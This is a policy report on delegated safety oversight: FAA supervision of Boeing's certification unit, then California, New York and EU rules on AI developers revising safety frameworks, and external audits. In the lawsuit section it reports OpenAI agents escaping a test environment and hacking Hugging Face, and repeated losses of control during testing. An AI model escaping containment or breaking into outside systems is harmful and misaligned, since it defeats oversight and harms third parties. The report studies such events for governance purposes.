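The inspector who reviewed 9 people blamed the small number on a lack of time and travel money. DOT OIG's statistician thought almost 60 would have been appropriate, enough to estimate the share of unit members with a given fault to within 10 percentage points at 90 percent confidence. The standard formula gives 58 for a group of 400. With a random sample of 9, the margin is about 27 points either way. If 28 percent of the 400 were doing faulty work, a random sample of 9 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

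The gap in oversight was wider at suppliers. The 16 people whose work the FAA reviewed all belonged to one company's unit and worked in the United States. The FAA reviewed none of the work of the 101 who worked abroad. It also did no ODA oversight of the unit members at a supplier that built entire fuselages for one type of aircraft.

Many findings were trivial. In one case the FAA faulted a company for putting its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official name. In another, the FAA and a company took more than a year to settle what to do about informal notes left in a project folder. After-the-fact review depends on orderly files, but these cases took time that the teams could have spent checking whether an approval was right. Four of the companies' own audits had recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, and the FAA offices had no consistent way of following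 them up.

DOT OIG made nine recommendations. The FAA accepted six and proposed new wording for the other three. The auditors had asked for guidance on how many unit members to sample, but the FAA preferred guidance on the "level of review" for certification functions. Its wording would have let it avoid setting any sample size, though organising reviews by function has some merit because a critical approval deserves more attention than a routine one, whoever signs it.

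### The 737 MAX audit and the Act of 2020

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. In its February 2021 audit, DOT OIG concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This may be partly because Boeing had not sent the FAA documents on changes to MCAS, which the inspector general found in 2020, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

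The auditors also found that the FAA had not yet introduced the risk-based oversight of ODAs it had promised after the 2015 audit. Engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing were struggling to combine oversight with their own certification work, and Boeing's arrangements did not give ODA unit members enough independence. The inspector general wanted changes beyond those the agency had already made (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations. Two were still open in 2026, neither of them about ODA oversight.

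The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the unit members selected by companies whose ODA covers the design of new aircraft types, and to assign them FAA advisers. The FAA explained these requirements when it published a draft of its new ODA order in 2024. The Act also prohibits companies from interfering with unit members' work. The final order expressly allows unit members to talk to the FAA directly, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Refines Aircraft Safety Approval Handbook*.

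By approving individual unit members, the FAA can keep out people who lack the experience to refuse a bad design or are too close to the project. It cannot do much for good members afterwards, because the company still decides their pay and promotion. An adviser can help by giving members someone outside the company to consult before a disagreement becomes a formal complaint. This will take a lot of FAA time at Boeing, whose unit has more than 1,000 members.

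Another provision required an independent panel to review companies that hold ODAs for large passenger aircraft, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel included specialists from NASA and the FAA. Starting in March 2023, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and carried out over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024, contains the panel's 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Members had to sign non-disclosure agreements and could not publish Boeing's proprietary material, so outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. Some employees told the panel that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

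The FAA agreed with every one of the review panel's recommendations. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA counted 44 addressed to Boeing, seven to itself and two to both.

### Pressure on unit members

The company pays unit members, but they must act independently of it. The 2005 rule requires the company to give them enough authority and to prevent other duties or interference from affecting their work for the FAA. A company can interfere without ordering a member to sign. FAA managers told DOT OIG that unit members were most likely to come under pressure during an aircraft's final inspection. Boeing could present an aircraft for inspection at any time, which might leave a member too little time to inspect it properly before the delivery date.

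Boeing reorganised its unit in 2021 to separate its management from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson for unit members. The panel thought these changes had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determined furloughs. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers began to treat them differently or gave them assignments they had not requested. Some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors. A supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay could also take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

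But the panel also heard that some employees had become reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members, because people could take a heated technical argument for interference. Junior engineers learn from such arguments, and the company may catch a design error earlier if a unit member can object while the design is still a draft. The panel therefore wanted Boeing to make clear that unit members could mentor engineers without compromising their independence.

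Unit members could also face pressure through the FAA. Agency staff described cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team without consulting either. When a unit member refuses a design and FAA managers then accept it, the member has less reason to refuse the next one. The panel recommended that managers consult the oversight team before deciding a disputed question.

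The FAA was slow to set up a system for complaints. In September 2022 it told ODA holders to revise their manuals so that they would report allegations of interference and resolve them promptly. Boeing sent its revision in December, but the FAA took more than two months to reply that the revision lacked necessary details. The final version appeared in June 2023. Boeing then reported allegations within 7 days, down from an average of almost six months, but it continued to leave out information the FAA needed to judge its investigations.

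DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. In September 2023, the agency added another layer of internal review to make its decisions more consistent, which raised its time limit from 30 days to 75. Even if decisions become more consistent, a year's wait leaves complainants with little protection while they work under the manager in question.

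### Penalties

In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and set up a safety management system, a company-wide process for identifying hazards and controlling risk. In February 2021 it agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two further cases, both involving unit members. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its ODA improperly and put undue pressure on members or interfered with them. The other concerned failures to follow quality procedures and similar pressure over an airworthiness inspection, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA said at the time that the 2020 Act allowed it to impose larger penalties for undue pressure.

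In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties for further violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply.

These sums are small compared with the cost of production mistakes. DOT OIG put Boeing's losses from rework on the 787 at more than $5.8 billion, over 4,000 times the 2021 settlement. A company that had pushed unit members to approve defective aircraft despite the prospect of such losses would be very unlikely to stop because of a possible $1 million fine. The fines do put on record that pressuring a unit member is a violation, even if the aircraft turns out to be safe.

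### More audits, chosen without data

The 2024 audit also covered FAA inspections of how Boeing's factories build aircraft, which are separate from the checks on what ODA unit members approve. But a unit member who certifies a finished aircraft cannot see inside every joint and has to rely on the factory having followed the approved design.

FAA policy required at least 54 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over fiscal years 2021 to 2023, and inspectors completed more than 300, but production problems persisted. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused exit on a two-month-old 737 MAX blew out in flight. A photograph taken at the factory showed the panel in place with retaining bolts missing from three visible positions.

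One reason was how inspectors chose what to audit. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. Inspectors generally picked processes they already knew or whatever was under way when they arrived. They usually came during weekday first shifts, although Boeing did some tasks only at other times. Their database recorded a process only if they had found a problem with it, so managers could not tell which processes had not been audited or how often audits found problems. Boeing had data on which areas and shifts at its 787 plant produced the most rework, but the FAA had not asked for it.

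Inspectors also tended to treat repeated faults as separate ones. Of 107 violations in inspection and testing at the 737 factory, they classed only 3 as systemic. They called one fault in a set of work instructions "isolated" even though Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. Boeing did not have to look for the root cause of a violation classed as isolated. The FAA's guidance set no threshold for how often a fault had to recur before it counted as systemic.

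The 787 fuselage was the clearest example of missing information. Boeing requires a first article inspection, a full check of an early part against its design, to show that a production process works. Of the seven fuselage sections, only one had a completed inspection on record, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. The FAA did not require its inspectors to read these records, and its manager for 787 production did not know that six were missing or incomplete. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevented errors, but the FAA could have requested the seven records with very little effort.

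DOT OIG made 16 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all. They included guidance on assessing risk within a factory, a structured plan for covering all of production, and a definition of a systemic fault.

### Taking back the right to certify aircraft

The FAA can suspend or end an ODA for any reason, or take back a single function. On 26 November 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, it stopped Boeing's ODA unit from issuing airworthiness certificates for that model. On 15 February 2022, after long delivery delays over production faults, it did the same for the 787. After each decision, only FAA inspectors could issue these certificates.

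The FAA's inspections of finished aircraft affected Boeing more directly than a fine. FAA inspectors set the schedule, so the company could no longer present an aircraft without notice and press for a quick answer. The agency also gained its own record of the aircraft's condition, but it had to find the staff for more than 900 inspections by August 2023.

That month, FAA officials asked to give the authority back. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. DOT OIG's auditors analysed the inspection data he provided and found that, for the 737, the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month between December 2020 and July 2023, or by nearly three per aircraft over the period. Inspectors may have become more thorough, which could explain some of the rise, but the data did not support the claim of improvement. For the 787, the FAA had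 done only three inspections before the request.

The officials also did not know that another FAA group had open investigations into pressure on unit members. The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when the panel blew out in January 2024, and the FAA kept the authority. DOT OIG then recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for returning it.

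The one good argument from the managers who favoured a return was that the FAA could not find out whether Boeing's new procedures for protecting unit members worked while those members were not doing the inspections. A partial return is one way to solve this problem. In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency's own inspectors. The FAA said this would free inspectors to watch more of the assembly work.

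Alternating weeks also makes it possible to compare what FAA inspectors and unit members find. If FAA inspectors find an average of ten problems per aircraft and unit members find four on similar aircraft from the same line, the unit members are probably missing problems or feel unable to report them. The comparison is fair only if Boeing cannot move aircraft with more problems into its own weeks.

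### The new oversight order

In 2015 the FAA promised to revise its ODA order by 31 March 2017 and to base oversight on risk. The order, *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures, Including Change 3* (FAA, 2013), remained in effect until 30 March 2026, about nine years after that deadline. The FAA (2025) announced the replacement, Order 8100.15C, in November 2025.

The new order abolishes the annual checklist and the two-yearly audit. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), teams now spread their checks through the year and plan them over one to four years, depending on the complexity of the company's authorization and its performance. They examine eight parts of the ODA, including its records, unit members, internal audits and corrective actions. Each team has 90 days to approve its first plan, and companies have 12 months to submit revised manuals.

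The FAA sets the minimum number of checks on each function by multiplying severity by likelihood. Severity reflects how serious an error in that function could be. For likelihood, the agency counts the corrective actions that the company has not yet carried out and gives more weight to those that involve systemic problems.

This responds to the complaint that teams treated every function alike. But a corrective action exists only after someone has found a problem, so a function that nobody has examined closely will look as safe as one that several reviewers have found sound. The weighting also depends on reviewers recognising systemic faults, which FAA inspectors at Boeing's factories seldom did. The agency could reduce both problems by checking a few functions at random, whatever their score. It plans to monitor the scoring and can revise it without changing the order.

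### The case for delegation and the case against

Much of the argument for delegation concerns the industry's size. The FAA oversees more than 200,000 aircraft and 5,400 operators, and it told DOT OIG in 2015 that production and repair would suffer unacceptable delays without ODAs. It also finds one organisation easier to manage than many individual designees, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), an article from a trade association for aviation businesses. Manufacturers' engineers know their own designs better than most government reviewers could. To replace them, the FAA would have to hire enough specialists from the same small pool, and both Boeing and the FAA were already losing experienced staff when the expert panel visited.

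Supporters can also point to the FAA's historical safety record, which DOT OIG called excellent even in its audit of the MAX. Much of that record dates from years when manufacturers were approving some of their own work. This is good evidence that delegation can be safe, but weaker evidence for any particular version of it, because the FAA has changed how much it delegates, who chooses the unit members and how it checks them.

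Critics of delegation can argue that the FAA depends on the company's own account where it most needs an independent one. The FAA learned of design changes from what Boeing submitted, and of pressure on unit members from what Boeing chose to include in its reports. Boeing itself disclosed about 63 percent of the nearly 1,100 noncompliance cases that the FAA opened on the company in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

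That last figure can also be read favourably. The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations that a company promptly discloses and corrects, and a company that reports hundreds of them is evidently looking for its mistakes. But the FAA would need an independent estimate of the total to know whether Boeing was reporting most of its violations or only a small share. Random inspections could provide that estimate, but inspectors chose their audits by habit and convenience, so the agency could not calculate it.

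The inspector general did not recommend abolishing delegation in any of the four audits, and in 2015 he called it essential to the FAA's certification goals. The dispute is over which findings the FAA should make itself and how it should check the rest. Its experience with airworthiness certificates suggests that it could check delegated work by temporarily doing that work itself. When the FAA did the final inspections for a time, it obtained figures that did not come from Boeing's unit, and those figures contradicted its own officials' impression that quality was improving.

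## Legal duties to file and justify changes to AI safety policies, 2023 to 2026

Reactor operators and aircraft manufacturers needed a licence or certificate from a regulator before they could approve any change themselves. AI developers wrote their first safety frameworks without a regulator, and legislators later set out what developers must publish, file and keep when they change those frameworks. None of these duties requires prior approval, so developers approve every revision themselves.

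### Voluntary frameworks, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three treat substantial help with a biological weapon as a dangerous capability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

A company could rewrite its safety framework whenever it liked. In October 2024 Anthropic set itself a fairly strict procedure, under which its board would approve changes and the company would publish the new version, with a change log, before it took effect. But the procedure was part of the policy, so the board could change it too. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI published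 the new version, but it did not have to notify any authority, and nobody could demand an explanation.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) opens with findings that describe voluntary frameworks as an industry best practice, but add that some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient to protect the public. In 2026, KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates leading AI companies on safety, that many of them were "quietly walking back safety commitments".

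### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, making California the first state with a law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect in January 2026. Its safety framework duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

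Such a company must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its criteria for updating the framework. The law prescribes the subjects but sets no standard for what the company writes about them. A company could therefore legally raise its thresholds so that fewer models counted as dangerous, although it could not delete them.

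The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years, but it does not have to send the unredacted text to the state.

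Developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the Cal OES website, restates the duty to send these summaries.

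AI developers file these summaries much more often than reactor licensees file theirs, but the summaries cover risks and need not mention changes to the framework. They are also exempt from the state's public records law, while 50.59 summary reports are public. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the safety incident reports it receives but not the quarterly summaries, which could therefore go unread, as those filed with the NRC did.

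### Employees who report a violation

At Millstone, an engineer exposed a practice that no summary report would have revealed. SB 53 is meant to protect people in a similar position. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

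If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation. But weakening a framework is not in itself a violation if the developer publishes and justifies the change. To be protected, an employee who objects to such a change would have to reasonably believe that it created a specific and substantial danger, which is difficult to establish when the danger depends on a model that the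 company has not finished training.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, the amendments brought the Act into line with California's law.

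California and New York impose identical duties on safety frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer that has justified a material modification in California should therefore be able to use the same document in New York.

New York differs from California mainly in who supervises developers. The amended Act sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to administer the law and receive developers' reports. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement giving its identity, contact details and, if it is closely held, its owners. It will also pay a share of the department's costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.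 The office can use the statements to identify the companies it supervises and the fees to help fund its work, while California requires no such registration or fee.

New York's amendments, however, removed a provision of the original bill that would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

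### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one accepted way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

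Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory that updates its framework must include a change log with a version number, a date, and an explanation of how and why it changed the text. It must give the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. It must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework or its adherence to it has become inadequate.

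The Code also requires signatories to keep documentation on each model, including its evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The EU therefore requires firms to give its regulator more information than California does, but may require them to publish less.

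Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these developers. It can demand documents and information, conduct its own evaluation of a model and, in serious cases, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer for breaking the Act, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer to one. The Act requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential, so the Commission can question a developer about a revised framework without the public finding out.

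| Element | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Unredacted text of published documents, kept for five years | Framework duties identical to California's | Change log for any update; model documentation kept for ten years |
| Summary | Modified framework and justification published within 30 days, if the change is material; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to Cal OES | Same publication duty; disclosure statement and reports to the new office | Unredacted update to the AI Office within five business days |
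| Inspection | None routine | None routine | None routine; Commission can demand information and evaluate models |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### One change under the three sets of rules

To see how the deadlines work, suppose a developer's framework requires four weeks of outside testing before the developer releases a model with dangerous hacking abilities. On Monday 1 March 2027 its board cuts this to one week, and on 10 March the developer releases such a model.

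The developer must give the AI Office the new text and the change log by 8 March, two days before the release. The Office can ask questions, but the developer does not have to wait for its response before releasing the model. In California and New York, if the change is material, the developer has until 31 March to publish the new text and its justification. The developer could therefore sell the model for three weeks before the public learned that the testing rule had changed.

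Someone might notice the change earlier, because a large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. A reader who remembered the four-week rule could ask why the testing had been so short. The law gives the developer the same 30 days to publish the new framework and the justification, so the developer would have a good answer if a regulator argued that the duty to publish the framework in force means the new text must go online at once and only the justification can wait.

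### Who decides that a change is material

In California, the developer is the first to decide whether a change to its own policy is material, much as a reactor licensee makes the first decision at screening. It must publish a justification only if it decides the change is material.

SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out soon after Newsom signed the bill. A reactor licensee can consult NRC guidance when it screens a change, but an AI developer has only the undefined word "material" to rely on. Cutting outside testing from four weeks to one looks material, unlike correcting a spelling mistake. But a developer could also replace "will conduct" with "will generally conduct", or move a list of required tests from the framework into an internal manual, and describe either change as editorial even though it could matter a great deal.

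The law also doesn't require the developer to record why it considered a change immaterial, so California's attorney general, unlike an NRC inspector, might have no such record to request.

The published text partly makes up for this. A safety framework is a single document that anyone can save and compare with the next version, so an unannounced edit is easier to discover than a wrongly screened change to one of the thousands of reactor components that outsiders never see. It is much harder for outsiders to detect a change in how the company applies the same wording.

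The EU Code avoids most of the problem by requiring firms to record every update in a change log and notify the AI Office. If the Office has enough staff to read all the updates, it can then decide for itself which ones matter.

No California agency is clearly responsible for defining "material." Under SB 53, the Department of Technology is to recommend updates each year to three definitions, all of them about which models and developers the law covers. New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That office could define the term, and developers that operate in both states would probably follow its definition in California too.

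### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began about a month after the law took effect and concerned the meaning of a framework that OpenAI had not formally changed. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model against behaviour such as deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and the company's response.

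OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

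The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule it out, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the framework was ambiguous. He accused OpenAI of failing to follow its plan or update it before the release.

Under SB 53, a developer whose framework would block a release can either comply with the framework or change it and justify any material change. OpenAI's clarification is hard to classify as either. If the company's reading was the original meaning, it had complied and had nothing to justify. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI had broken it. A third possibility is that the safety report changed the framework by adding a condition that readers could not have found there before. In that case, the clarification might have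 been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish the modified framework and a justification.

The NRC had a similar dispute with the nuclear industry over the phrase "may be increased", but it could end it by rewriting its own rule. In California, only a court can settle what a developer's framework requires, and only after the attorney general sues. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

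The Midas Project's procedural point is more persuasive than its technical one. Outsiders could not test how autonomous the model was, but OpenAI could easily have clarified its framework before the release. To its credit, OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, so critics were disputing it within days.

### The Hugging Face attack and the state's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did not trigger the duty to report incidents under California's SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026)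 reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Newsom had vetoed.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It proposed mandatory monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quoted Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that such rules could form a "moat" around established developers because new ones would struggle to pay for compliance. This concern is fair for constant monitoring, which takes engineers and computing power, but much weaker for a duty to explain a revised framework. Writing an explanation takes a few days of staff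 time, and companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how it monitored and contained its models.

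These allegations closely match SB 53's prohibitions on breaking one's own framework and on making misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance. Yet the state brought its two claims under the older Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). An unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still be relevant. The choice also has a practical advantage, because SB 53 provides for a civil penalty, while the state wants a court to order secure testing and better monitoring and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

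The complaint also gives some idea of how well the attorney general can examine a developer's records without inspectors. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not give details of all the incidents. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. An NRC inspector can read the file at a plant, whereas California's lawyers were still arguing over documents four months after the attack.

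Four advocacy groups have also gone to court. On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) named Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so the groups also relied on the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, which would be hard to show for a group that merely objects to a weakened framework.

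### Penalties and revenue

SB 53's penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million. Another draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York similarly cut its penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists these amounts and a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement.

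The largest developers now take in tens of billions of dollars a year. The table compares the caps with three illustrative levels of revenue, starting at the threshold for SB 53's framework duties:

| Annual revenue | SB 53 cap as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | New York cap for a repeat violation | EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 0.6% | €15 million |
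| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 0.06% | $150 million |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | 0.006% | $1.5 billion |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If it broke its framework to release a model one day early, and this raised that day's revenue by 1 percent, it would gain more than California's maximum penalty for one violation. It would pay that maximum only if the attorney general found out, sued and won the full amount. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company is 1,500 times as large.

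The size of the penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not explain. Releasing a model without a promised safeguard could be one violation, or one for each day the model stays on sale. The suit against OpenAI, which seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, raises the same issue on a smaller scale. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far higher.

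### Whether a published justification changes much

Supporters of disclosure can argue that the public is a better inspector than the NRC. Any researcher, journalist or rival company can read every published revision, whereas NRC inspectors see only a small sample of change determinations. The Midas Project made its allegation within days of the model's release, at no cost to the state. A justification helps readers because it commits the company to a reason. If a developer writes that it has shortened outside testing because its own tests are now more sensitive, people can ask for the evidence, and employees who know the claim is false have something specific to report. The company also risks a penalty for a materially misleading statement, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

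SB 53 does not require anyone to assess a developer's justification for changing its safety policy. A developer could comply fully by publishing, on time, a statement that it dropped a safeguard because competitors do not use it. The law sets no minimum content for the justification, so a sentence about "evolving best practices" might also be enough. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained to Nolan that the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed and be honest about it.

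Outsiders also depend on what the company publishes. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, they could compare the framework with the safety report but not examine the tests or expert judgements behind OpenAI's conclusion. The Midas Project could not compel OpenAI to answer. A company that expects little attention from customers or the press can ignore its critics.

SB 53 may even make frameworks less useful to these readers. A developer can now face a penalty for breaking its framework, so every precise promise in it is a legal risk. Its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will test for four weeks" with "we will test as appropriate", which is almost impossible to violate. The developer would have to justify that change once, if it is material, and could rely on the vaguer wording afterward. In the 1990s, NRC staff wanted limits on removing detail from safety analysis reports, but California has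 no equivalent limits for frameworks.

The duty to publish is still worth having. It makes quietly weakening a policy riskier, and it leaves a dated record that a court or future regulator can use. But it works best when promises are clear, and developers decide how clearly to write them. New York's office could reduce this weakness by requiring a justification to quote the old and new wording side by side, name the models affected and give the evidence for the change, so that readers could at least see what the company had given up.

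## External auditors of AI safety policies, 2025 to 2026

Under SB 53, a developer has to justify a material change to its safety framework, but nobody has to check whether the justification is true. External auditors, who check whether a firm followed its own policy or the law, could do that. Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires such audits, California will register auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The Illinois requirement takes effect in 2028, so no developer had been audited under it by December 2026.

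### What an auditor could check after a revision

In the earlier example, a developer's board cuts outside testing of models with dangerous hacking abilities from four weeks to one. An auditor arriving some months later could check whether the company recorded the change, classed it correctly, justified it truthfully and then followed the new rule.

To check the record, the auditor would compare every version of the framework with what the company published. The comparison should also include the internal manuals that staff use to apply the framework, because a company can shorten its tests there without changing the public text.

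The auditor would then look at how the company classified each edit. A developer seldom revises its framework more than a few times a year, so an auditor could read every edit, including those the company called editorial, whereas NRC inspectors can only sample a licensee's screenings. The auditor may have to ask staff why they called an edit editorial, since the developer was not necessarily required to record its reasons.

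Auditors need deeper access to check the justification for a change. Suppose the company wrote that it had shortened outside testing because its own tests were now more sensitive. The auditor would ask for the test results the board had when it voted, and read the board papers and staff messages from the weeks before. If staff discussed a launch date in those messages and never mentioned sensitivity, the published reason is probably not the main one.

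Finally, the auditor would pick models that the company released after the change and check when outside testers received each one, what access they had, and when managers approved the release. A company that promises a week of testing but allows only three days has broken its framework, even if it had good reasons for the revision.

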